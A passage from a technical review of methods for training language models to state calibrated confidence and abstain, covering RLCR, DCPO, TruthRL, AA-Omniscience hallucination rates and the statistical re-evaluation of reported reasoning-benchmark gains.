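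| Average | 53.9 / 56.2 | 0.46 / 0.21 | 0.50 / 0.68 | 0.59 |

ECE falls by more than half on average, but it improves on only four of the six benchmarks. It stays the same on GSM8K and more than triples on CommonsenseQA. The model trained on correctness alone was again almost certain of every answer, so its ECE equals its error rate on every benchmark and is low only where errors are rare.

The last column gives an estimate of RLCR's mean confidence, calculated from its accuracy and ECE on the assumption that the model is mostly overconfident or mostly underconfident on each benchmark. Accuracy ranges from 12% to 91%, while the estimated confidence stays between about 0.46 and 0.66. The model seems to have learned a moderate level of confidence on HotpotQA and carried it over to tasks where it was much too high or too low. A constant confidence of 0.60 would give an average ECE of 0.23, only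 slightly worse than RLCR's 0.21.

The other two scores show that RLCR learned to do more than state a constant confidence. Stating 60% for every answer would give an average Brier score of 0.25, compared with 0.21 for RLCR, and an AUROC of 0.5. RLCR's AUROC is above 0.7 on four benchmarks, although on GPQA it is barely distinguishable from chance. A developer could therefore use its confidence to sort answers within an unfamiliar task, but would need some labelled examples from that task before trusting the percentages. Damani and colleagues also found that, on unfamiliar tasks, the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question, so the confidences added up to more than 100%.

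The higher average accuracy comes almost entirely from MATH-500 and GSM8K. On MATH-500, the untrained model scored 46.8%, so RLCR avoided a drop in accuracy that the correctness reward had caused and did not add a new skill.

### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

RLCR applies a single reward to the whole response, including the reasoning. Ma and colleagues argue that this creates a conflict between accuracy and calibration. They give a proof that when a model is overconfident, the update that raises accuracy most directly also raises confidence, which works against calibration.

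The proof treats accuracy as a fixed target, so it leaves out part of the effect. Suppose training moves 10 percentage points of probability from a wrong solution with a confidence of 0.8 to a right one with a confidence of 0.9. Mean confidence rises by 1 point, but accuracy rises by 10, so the gap between them shrinks by 9. As long as each solution's confidence stays the same, such a shift cannot widen the gap in an overconfident model. A real conflict could only come from changes in the confidence of individual solutions, which the proof does not cover.

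Their method, decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), applies the usual correctness reward to the reasoning and answer tokens and a separate reward to the tokens that state the confidence. The confidence reward is the negative absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target. The target is the average of the answer's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong) and the fraction of right answers in its group of eight. If two of the eight are right, the target is 0.625 for the right answers and 0.125 for the wrong ones.

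An absolute difference is not a proper scoring rule. If the model cannot tell which two of the eight are right, its best policy is to state 0.125 every time, even though it is right 25% of the time. With a squared difference, the best choice would have been 0.25. The paper's theorem on calibration assumes a proper rule, so it does not apply to Ma and colleagues' reward.

The method nevertheless worked well on the five mathematics benchmarks:

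| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO, token probability | 60.4% | 0.248 |
| GRPO, stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO, target from the group only | 60.5% | 0.209 |
| DCPO, target from the answer's own result only | 58.7% | 0.138 |
| DCPO's two rewards without the separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |

RLCR and DCPO had nearly the same ECE, so they differed mainly in accuracy. Most of RLCR's deficit comes from small competition sets. On AIME 2024, it scored 32.8% against DCPO's 41.6%, a gap of fewer than three problems out of 30. On the 500 problems of MATH-500, both scored 90.2%. GRPO lost three points when the model was also prompted to state its confidence, which left it only 0.9 points ahead of RLCR.

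The evidence that RLCR lowers accuracy is stronger for Llama-3.1-8B. On the MATH benchmark of mathematics problems, it scored 36.3% after GRPO, 28.8% after RLCR and 36.5% after DCPO. If the test had 500 problems, the gap between GRPO and RLCR is about two and a half standard errors. On three coding tests, Qwen3-8B averaged 51.4% after GRPO, 48.2% after RLCR and 51.5% after DCPO. Damani and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy in their two experiments, so the loss appears to depend on the model and the task.

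Separation does not fully explain the differences in calibration. Without separation, DCPO had an ECE of 0.258, much worse than RLCR, which also lacks separation. The Brier score may be a better reward than the absolute difference when one reward covers the whole response.

### Confidence targets and stated numbers

In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) kept the answers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fixed and used GRPO only to train its stated uncertainty. One version used a Brier reward based on whether each answer was right. The other used a graded target. To set this target, they sampled several answers to each question, measured how much their meanings varied, and converted this measure into a probability of error with a logistic curve fitted to held-out questions.

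| Reward for the stated uncertainty | Trivia questions: AUROC / ECE | GSM8K: AUROC / ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, with written reasoning | 0.662 / 0.342 | 0.622 / 0.223 |
| Brier score | 0.834 / 0.157 | 0.669 / 0.333 |
| Graded target | 0.815 / 0.072 | 0.667 / 0.032 |

The two rewards produced almost equally good rankings of answers, but their ECEs on GSM8K, which was not used in training, differed by a factor of ten. The Brier reward made ECE on GSM8K worse than it was without training. RLCR showed the same weakness on unfamiliar benchmarks, where the ranking of answers carried over better than the level of confidence. The graded target's low ECE on GSM8K is encouraging, but it comes from one model and one unfamiliar benchmark.

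Some later studies identify problems with training models to state their confidence as a number. According to *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026), models trained with GRPO, RLCR or DCPO state only a few different confidence values, and use the same ones for right and wrong answers. Because the model samples the number as text, the calibration reward can train it only through a single score for the sample. The paper proposes a confidence output that training can adjust directly by gradient descent, and reports better accuracy and calibration on mathematics and code. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* keeps the stated number and attributes the problem to the starting model. If that model nearly always outputs 95%, it rarely samples a 40% for the reward to reinforce. SFT before reinforcement learning, with targets taken from the model's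 own success rates, widened the range of values and improved calibration across 16 benchmarks. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends RLCR by also using the confidence that the model expresses about its reasoning process.

### Preference pairs with the same claims and different confidence

Preference optimisation is another way to train confidence separately. In *Think Through Uncertainty*, Liu and Wang (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write long factual answers, such as biographies. The model reasons about the question, then lists its claims with a confidence for each. In each preference pair, both answers make the same factual claims and differ only in the confidence given to each claim.

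The pairs come from a four-step process:

1. The model writes four answers to a question, and an automatic checker compares every claim with evidence from a web search.
2. The answer with the worst Brier score becomes the rejected one.
3. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, rewrites the confidence figures and the reasoning behind them but leaves the claims alone. It aims for more than 0.8 on supported claims, about 0.5 on inconclusive ones and nearly 0 on unsupported ones.
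4. The rewritten answer becomes the chosen one, and DPO trains the model on the pair.

The claims are the same on both sides, so their probabilities largely cancel in the DPO loss and most of the update comes from the difference in confidence. They do not cancel exactly, because the rewritten reasoning slightly changes the context for later claims.

Liu and Wang compared this step with GRPO from the same starting point on FactBench, a set of questions that tend to provoke factual errors:

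| Training | Accuracy of claims | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 78.1% | 0.605 | 0.157 | 0.200 |
| GRPO, calibration only | 78.5% | 0.602 | 0.136 | 0.197 |
| GRPO, correctness and calibration together | 83.9% | 0.621 | 0.143 | 0.188 |
| DPO on confidence pairs | 82.5% | 0.648 | 0.159 | 0.214 |
| DPO, then GRPO on correctness | 84.4% | 0.667 | 0.136 | 0.195 |

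DPO gave a clearly better ranking than either form of GRPO but slightly worsened ECE and the Brier score. Liu and Wang give AUROC more weight than ECE or the Brier score, but the Brier scores are poor. After DPO, a constant confidence of 82.5% would have scored 0.144, better than the model's 0.214.

The confidence targets in the chosen answers may be responsible. The rewriting model has access to the checker's results, so it assigns values near 0 or 1, but the model in training often lacks the information to predict those results. These pairs train it to separate supported from unsupported claims as sharply as possible, which helps the ranking, but they do not train it to assign 70% confidence to claims that are right 70% of the time.

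GRPO has a different problem with long answers because two sampled answers make different claims. The difference in their rewards therefore depends mostly on how many claims are correct and only slightly on how well calibrated their confidence is. When Liu and Wang rewarded correctness and calibration together, about 95% of the stated confidences rose above 0.9. Using pairs of answers with identical claims removes this source of noise.

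On the other two benchmarks, the DPO step raised AUROC from 0.598 to 0.656 on LongFact and from 0.618 to 0.688 on biographies. ECE on biographies fell from 0.438 to 0.195. Claim accuracy rose by 6 points on LongFact and 15 on biographies, which is surprising because the training never favours one claim over another. Liu and Wang conclude that better calibration helps the model write accurately. A simpler explanation may be that their system removes claims with a confidence below 0.8 from the final text. If the reported accuracy covers only the remaining claims, it would rise when the model gave its doubtful claims lower confidence, even if it wrote the same claims as before.

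## Counting wrong answers and abstentions separately

A model can make fewer errors without knowing more, as Liu and Wang's system does when it deletes doubtful claims. A model that replies "I don't know" instead of giving a wrong answer makes one fewer error but gets no more questions right. If a model must always answer, its error rate is 100% minus its accuracy. If it may abstain, there are three shares to track (right, wrong and abstained), and the share of wrong answers can fall a long way while the share of right answers stays the same.

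### Three models under different scoring rules

Suppose three models are given the same 100 questions. Model A abstains when its confidence is low, model B always answers, and model C answers only when its confidence is very high. The last three columns show scores that give 1 point for each right answer and subtract 1, 3 or 9 points for each wrong one.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
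| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 30 | −30 |
| B | 60 | 40 | 0 | 20 | −60 | −300 |
| C | 20 | 2 | 78 | 18 | 14 | 2 |

A and B have the same accuracy, although B makes four times as many errors. Ranking by error rate puts C first, although it answers only a third as many questions correctly as A. A model that abstained on every question would rank even higher, because it would make no errors. Subtracting points for errors accounts for both correct answers and errors, but the ranking then depends on the penalty. C overtakes A when the penalty exceeds 5 points per error.

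### The confidence at which answering pays

Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer $-k$. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is $p - k(1-p)$. This is better than the 0 points for abstaining when

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With a penalty of 1, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when confidence is above 50%. With a penalty of 3 the threshold is 75%, and with a penalty of 9 it is 90%. Ordinary accuracy has a penalty of 0, so any guess with some chance of being right is worth making. An examiner who wants a threshold of $t$ can set the penalty to $k = t/(1-t)$.

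A model can follow this rule only if its confidence is roughly calibrated. With a penalty of 1, a model that is 90% confident but right 40% of the time will answer and lose 0.2 points per question on average.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use the case where wrong answers carry no penalty to explain why models still state falsehoods confidently after extensive training. In the first half of their argument, which concerns pretraining, they prove that a calibrated base model must make errors about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

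Developers could later train the model to abstain on such questions, but most benchmarks give them no reason to. Under right-or-wrong grading, "I don't know" scores the same as an error, so abstaining is never the best strategy. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate answers on a scale and could give some credit for admitting uncertainty.

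"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes adding a confidence threshold for answering and the penalty for wrong answers to the instructions of existing benchmarks, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers. (The paper pairs a 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) Testers could then vary the threshold and check whether the model's rates of right and wrong answers change as they should. This would measure calibration from the model's behaviour, without asking it to state its confidence as a percentage.

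In a blog post accompanying the paper, OpenAI compared two of its own models on SimpleQA, the test of obscure facts:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score with penalty 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate but makes almost three times as many errors. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, both models score lower than one that always abstains. The two models differ in far more than their willingness to guess, so the comparison illustrates the scoring problem but doesn't show what caused the difference in errors.

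Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argued in *The Conversation* in 2025 that users would abandon a chatbot that declined a large share of their questions, and that estimating uncertainty would make each answer more expensive. These objections are commercial rather than mathematical, but they give companies a reason to keep a low confidence threshold for answering, whatever the benchmarks reward.

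Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories ignore the size of an error, so a long biography with one false date counts as wrong, just like one that is false throughout. *Innovation* (2026) points out a limit of the earlier theory behind the pretraining result. That theory defines a fact as whatever the source documents could contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia counts as hallucinating whenever it makes a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. This limit does not affect the argument about scoring.

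A larger gap is that the scoring argument describes the best strategy for a test-taker but does not show that benchmark scoring made current models guess. Training copies of one model under two scoring rules can at least show whether the rule encourages guessing when used as the training reward.

### TruthRL's three-way reward

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment with GRPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their binary reward gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know". Their three-way reward gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

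GRPO compares each reward with the group's average. Under the three-way reward, a group with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions has an average of −0.5. An abstention scores 0, which is above that average, so training makes abstention more likely. With five right answers, one wrong one and two abstentions, the average is +0.5 and training makes abstention less likely. Training therefore favours abstention whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group. Wei and colleagues write that abstention is at a disadvantage in any group with a right answer, but the first example shows that this is not always true. Under the binary reward, an abstention never scores higher than a wrong answer.

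The researchers trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, with and without retrieved documents. The prompt always allowed "I don't know", and Llama-3.3-70B judged the answers. The table gives the percentages right, wrong and abstained, averaged over the four benchmarks. The abstained percentage is 100 minus the other two.

| Model and setting | Untrained | Binary reward | Three-way reward |
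| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, with documents | 37.7 / 54.1 / 8.2 | 52.2 / 47.7 / 0.1 | 44.4 / 18.8 / 36.8 |
| Llama, without | 32.1 / 53.1 / 14.8 | 36.7 / 63.3 / 0.0 | 31.0 / 20.5 / 48.5 |
| Qwen, with documents | 38.6 / 46.5 / 14.9 | 47.9 / 50.1 / 2.0 | 37.6 / 14.6 / 47.8 |
| Qwen, without | 22.7 / 61.4 / 15.9 | 28.6 / 70.6 / 0.8 | 18.6 / 12.9 / 68.5 |

The binary reward had the effect expected from Kalai and colleagues' argument. Abstention almost disappeared and accuracy rose in all four settings, but errors also rose in three of them.

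### More right answers or more abstentions

The three-way reward reduced errors mainly by increasing abstentions. Errors fell by 32 to 49 percentage points compared with the untrained models, but accuracy rose only for Llama with documents, by 6.7 points, and fell by 1 to 4 points in the other three settings. The paper's headline result, a drop in errors from 43.5% to 19.4% on CRAG, comes from Llama with documents. About two-thirds of that drop corresponds to extra abstentions and one-third to extra right answers.

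Abstaining more is still an improvement if the model mostly abstains on questions it would otherwise get wrong. Compared with the binary reward, the three-way reward lowered accuracy by 6 to 10 points but lowered the error rate by 29 to 58 points. On balance, only 12% to 22% of the additional abstentions replaced a right answer. With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 50%. The abstentions were far below that threshold, so most of them were worthwhile.

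Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. With a reward of $u$ for abstaining, answering pays when $p > (1+u)/2$. The results are for Llama on CRAG with documents:

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

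Abstentions rose with the threshold, as the formula predicts. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to +0.5 increased abstentions by 9.7 percentage points, of which 6.1 replaced right answers and 3.6 replaced wrong ones. About 63% of the replaced answers would therefore have been right, which is within the expected range of 50% to 75%.

The researchers conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining works best, because it gives the largest difference between right and wrong answers. But that measure also gives abstention a value of 0, so it favours the model trained on the same rule. If each abstention were worth half a point, the model trained with +0.5 would score higher, 51.6 to 49.2.

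The reward also depends on a reliable grader. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that checked answers during training with a simple rule, errors on CRAG fell to 3.6%, but their scores imply that accuracy fell to zero. The rule may have rejected correct answers worded differently from the answer key, so answering rarely earned the reward and abstaining became the better choice.

On GSM8K, which was not used in training, Llama's errors fell from 16.3% to 12.7%. Abstentions rose by 2.0 points and accuracy by 1.6, which is little more than the noise on a test of this size. The lowest error rate, 6.4%, came from R-Tuning, a form of SFT that teaches the model to say "I don't know" to questions it never solved in 256 attempts. That model solved only 2.4% of the problems and abstained on 91.3%.

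### DPO with "I don't know" as the chosen answer

Wei and colleagues also trained Llama with DPO. For questions with no correct answer in 256 attempts, the chosen response was "I don't know" and the rejected one a wrong answer. For all other questions, they used right-over-wrong pairs. Iterative DPO continued from the resulting model and rebuilt the pairs in each round. These averages cover the four benchmarks with documents:

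| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| DPO | 41.0% | 51.1% | 7.9% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 44.3% | 48.7% | 7.0% |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 45.6% | 45.7% | 8.7% |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 44.3% | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 40.8% | 42.8% | 16.4% |
| TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

After three rounds, iterative DPO was as accurate as TruthRL. TruthRL's error rate was 13 points lower entirely because it abstained more often. A fourth round of DPO undid much of the progress, so a developer would need separate validation questions to decide when to stop.

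Wei and colleagues attribute TruthRL's advantage to learning from fresh answers throughout training, but the labels also differed. If the model solved a question at least once in 256 attempts, the preferred response in the DPO data was a right answer, never an abstention. TruthRL's reward favours abstention on any question that the model gets wrong more often than right. The DPO pairs therefore encouraged guessing at success rates where TruthRL's reward discouraged it. A fairer comparison would make "I don't know" the preferred response in the DPO data for every question with a success rate below 50%.

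### AA-Omniscience in autumn 2026

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes separate figures for accuracy and guessing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced its benchmark of factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. The main score, as Artificial Analysis (2025) defined it at launch, gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, the same values as TruthRL's reward. The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate":

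$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The denominator excludes questions the model answered correctly. A rate of 50% therefore means the model gave wrong answers to half of the remaining questions, which may be a small share of the whole test.

In the 2025 results, Grok 4 and GPT-5 each answered 39% of questions correctly, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. They therefore gave wrong answers to about 39% and 49% of all questions, for main scores of about 0 and −10. Only three leading models scored above zero at launch, so most would have scored at least as well by abstaining on every question.

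Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon on the same version of the benchmark. These rates alone do not show which model is more useful, because they do not measure how much each one knows. Artificial Analysis gives Astra's accuracy only as a rank, second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 79%. Its written results include no accuracy percentage for Argon.

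If, for example, Astra answered 75% of all questions correctly, it would get about 15% wrong and have a main score of 60. Argon has a much lower hallucination rate, so it would match that score with an accuracy of about 62%. If Argon's accuracy were lower than that, Astra would score higher despite guessing far more often.

Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy and the highest main score, 67. The difference between its accuracy and its main score implies that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. That is roughly 57% of the questions it did not get right, nearly the same hallucination rate as Astra's. An earlier edition of Artificial Analysis's benchmark page listed the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model can reach such a low rate by declining nearly every question it cannot answer, even if it can answer very few.

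"Hallucination rate" can also refer to different measures. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, first gave a rate of 4.2% and later 2%. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 51% for the same model on AA-Omniscience. Between the two tests, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so the rise to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra does not show that the newer model guesses more.

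None of these figures isolates the effect of preference optimisation. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51%, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the new model to advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. Astra and Argon come from different companies and differ in their training data and methods at every stage. To measure what preference training contributed, a developer would have to test the same model immediately before and after that stage, using the same questions and prompt, and report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions each time.

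## Re-running published reasoning gains with more seeds and matched baselines

Testing a model before and after training can still give a misleading gain if the first score is too low or either score comes from a lucky run. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-tested published mathematics models to see how many gains held up. Most were small open models trained with either reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers or SFT on a stronger model's solutions.

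### Seeds, decoding settings and hardware

A random seed fixes the draws that pick each token, so a new seed gives new solutions from an unchanged model. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 20 seeds each on AIME 2024 (30 problems), AMC 2023 (40 problems from an easier competition) and MATH-500. They then varied other parts of the test:

| What changed | Largest movement in accuracy |
| --- | --- |
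| Seed | 15 points |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 15 points |
| Top-p, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens | 8 points |
| Computing cluster | 8 points |
| Evaluation software | 4.5 points |

The paper describes seed effects of 5 to 15 points as standard deviations. But independent sampling on 30 problems cannot produce a standard deviation above about 9 points, and most of the AIME 2024 standard deviations it reports are between 3 and 8. The larger figures are probably the difference between the best and worst runs.

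Some of the other effects may also be seed noise. The 4.5-point software difference comes from three runs of one model, with 20 correct answers out of 90 in one program and 16 in the other. A different chip can act like a new seed, because a tiny rounding difference may change one token and then the rest of the solution.

Prompt format and output length also affected scores. Instruction-tuned models did worse without their usual chat template, and a short output limit cut off solutions before the final answer. For their published results, some developers sampled 64 solutions per problem and allowed 32,768 tokens for each, while others took a single solution of at most 3,000 tokens.

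### Gains that survived the retest

Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested all the models with the same software and hardware, tuning the temperature for each. They averaged results over ten seeds on the small competition sets and three on the larger benchmarks. The table shows the percentage accuracy of some of the models, with each starting model listed above those trained from it.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
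| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | Starting model | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | Reinforcement learning | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
| FastCuRL | Reinforcement learning | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Starting model | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Reinforcement learning | 22.7 | 10.7 | 76.9 |
| LIMR | Reinforcement learning | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 |
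| Oat-Zero | Reinforcement learning | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Starting model | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 |
| OpenThinker | SFT | 30.5 | 26.0 | 88.3 |

The published gains for the Open-RS models were 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but the retest found no significant improvement. Among the models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, only DeepScaleR improved significantly across the benchmarks. Reinforcement learning helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B much more, adding 12 to 15 points on MATH-500. LIMR and Oat-Zero also gained 7 to 10 points on AIME 2024 but almost nothing on AIME 2025, which Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret as overfitting to the older test.

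They also conclude that SFT generalises better than reinforcement learning. OpenThinker's large gains support this, but it learned from solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, whereas most of the reinforcement learning runs had only answer keys. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the stronger model's solutions.

The retest also measured how often a model solved a problem at least once in ten attempts. DeepScaleR's advantage over its starting model on AIME 2024 was 9.0 points with one attempt but 0.2 with ten, so it had mostly become more reliable on problems its starting model could already solve occasionally. For s1.1-7B, another model trained by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, the advantage over its starting model grew from 5.7 points with one attempt to 13.5 with ten.

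### Two understated baselines

In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning. They compared each paper's reported accuracy before training with official figures or with the retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues, and found that most of the papers had understated this starting accuracy.

One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, had reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 points on MATH-500 when GRPO rewarded its answers at random, compared with 29.1 points when GRPO rewarded correct answers. In another, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single algebra or geometry problem.

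| MATH-500 accuracy | Random rewards, 7B model | One training example, 1.5B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training, as reported | 49.4 | 36.0 |
| Before training, re-measured | 64.3 | 51.7 |
| After training, as reported | 70.8 | 73.6 |
| Reported gain | 21.4 | 37.6 |
| Gain over the re-measured baseline | 6.5 | 21.9 |

The last row is only a rough guide, because its two scores come from different test setups. A setup that raises the score before training might also raise the score after it. Testing both versions of the model in the same setup would settle this. Hochlehnert and colleagues did so for other models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found gains of 12 to 15 points, about half the gain that *Spurious Rewards* reports for correct rewards.

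*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up on baselines by the *Spurious Rewards* team, reports that the team's results held with several prompts and that the untrained model was extremely sensitive to wording. Adding meaningless placeholder text to the question raised the model's accuracy by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, and also beat the prompt that Hochlehnert and colleagues had used. The model therefore has no single correct baseline. But the result also supports the critics, since a nonsense prompt raised accuracy almost as much as training on random rewards did.

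Researchers still disagree about why random rewards help. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists three explanations. GRPO's limit on the size of updates may favour behaviours the model already has, such as reasoning in code. The model may have memorised the benchmark, since it could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems from their first 60%, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Or the effect may depend on how strong the model already is. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) supports the third explanation, because it found that random rewards helped only on tasks a model was already good at.

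Wang, Yang and colleagues had checked their own result for this problem. When they rewarded the 1.5B model for any answer that the grading program could read, right or wrong, its accuracy rose from 36.0% to about 65%. Putting their algebra problem and a worked solution in the prompt, with no training, raised it to 59.0%. For the 7B model, the same prompt raised accuracy from 51.0% to 75.4%, close to the 79.2% reached by training on that problem. Most of the gain therefore didn't require teaching the model new mathematics, though training on correct answers still added several points.

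The grading program marked 36.0% of the untrained 1.5B model's answers correct, and a second language model, told to ignore formatting, marked 35.8% correct. The low starting score therefore did not come from the program overlooking correct answers. About 40% of the untrained model's outputs ended in repeated text, and many never reached an answer. Saving the untrained model's weights at higher numerical precision raised its score from 36.0% to 39.6%.

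### When the answer moves into a box

In other cases the grader does miss answers. Mathematics models usually learn to put the final answer in a LaTeX box, and many grading programs check the box first. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) graded the same stored outputs with public grading programs and again with a program that also accepts answers stated in the text.

Lyu used four pairs of 7B models, each a base model and a version trained by reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics. On three multiple-choice tests of other subjects, the trained models scored an average of 22.5 points higher than the base models when graded by the public programs, but only 4.0 points higher when graded by the second program, so about 82% of the gain came from a change in answer format. When language models read the answers instead, the figure was 77%. For a 32B pair trained with a different recipe,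 it was only 2%, because that base model already put its answers in the box when asked. Lyu wrote the prompts and chose the grading programs, so the 82% is not an estimate for any published result.

### The standard error of a 30-question test

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024. For a single run at that accuracy, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.287 \times 0.713}{30}} = 0.083$$

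or 8.3 percentage points. Ten runs produce 300 answers, and replacing 30 with 300 in the formula would give 2.6 points. That figure is far too small, because the test still has only 30 problems. If they happen to suit the model, all ten runs benefit.

Miller's formula, given earlier, accounts for this. The model's scores had a standard deviation of 4.8 points across seeds, which implies an answer variance of 30 × 0.048², or 0.069. The total variance is 0.287 × 0.713, or 0.205, so about 0.136 comes from differences between problems. With ten runs, the standard error is

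$$\sqrt{\frac{0.136 + 0.069/10}{30}} = 0.069$$

Ten times the computation reduced the standard error from 8.3 points to 6.9, and no number of further runs could bring it below 6.7. A table that gives only the spread across seeds omits this 6.7-point error, which is the larger source of uncertainty.

The same problem arises when several questions share a text. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get every question about it wrong. Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points on DROP when he treated each passage as a cluster, compared with 0.44 when he treated every question as independent.

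Setting the temperature to zero makes repeated runs nearly identical but does not remove all the noise in the score. A problem that the model solved 60% of the time when sampling may now count as always solved, and one it solved 40% of the time as never solved. Some of the variance between answers to the same problem then becomes variance between problems, which more runs cannot reduce.

Researchers should compare two models problem by problem. Suppose model A solves 9 of the 30 problems and model B solves 13. Treating the scores as independent gives a standard error of 12.3 points for the 13.3-point difference. Now suppose that both models solved the same 8 problems, that A alone solved 1 and that B alone solved 5. The 24 problems on which they agree give no evidence about which is better, and the standard error falls to 7.8 points. Even so, if the models were equally good, six disagreements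 would split at least as unevenly as 5 to 1 22% of the time. This comparison requires the results for each problem, which many papers do not include.

Miller also shows how to calculate in advance the smallest gain a test can reliably detect. With the spread of difficulty in his example and a correlation of 0.5 between the models, a 30-question test with ten runs per model has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 17 points. If the correlation is 0.9, as it might be for a model and its fine-tuned copy, the detectable gain falls to about 11 points. Under Miller's assumptions, a test needs about 730 questions to detect a gain of 3 points. He reports 969 because he uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference, which should be 1/12.

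### Averaging by task or by question

Suppose that two training methods are tested on a set of 30 problems and another of 500:

| | 30-question test | 500-question test | Average by task | Average by question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Method A | 12 right (40%) | 400 right (80%) | 60.0% | 77.7% |
| Method B | 9 right (30%) | 415 right (83%) | 56.5% | 80.0% |

Method A wins when each task has equal weight, and method B wins when each question does. In the average by task, one question on the small test counts as much as 17 on the large one, so A's three extra correct answers on the small test outweigh B's 15 on the large one. Averaging by task makes sense if the two skills matter equally, but it gives the noisier test a large influence. In the six-benchmark average that Wang, Yang and colleagues report, each AIME problem has more than 22 times the weight of each of the 675 OlympiadBench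 problems.

### Picking the best of many results

Suppose that 20 training setups all produce models with a true accuracy of 30%, and that noise gives their scores a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of the 20 will score about 39% on average, so a paper that reported only that setup would show a 9-point gain due entirely to noise. On 500 similar questions, this false gain would be about 2 points. Small test sets like those of Yao and colleagues are especially risky for choosing the best setup. Retesting the chosen setup on new questions removes the false gain.

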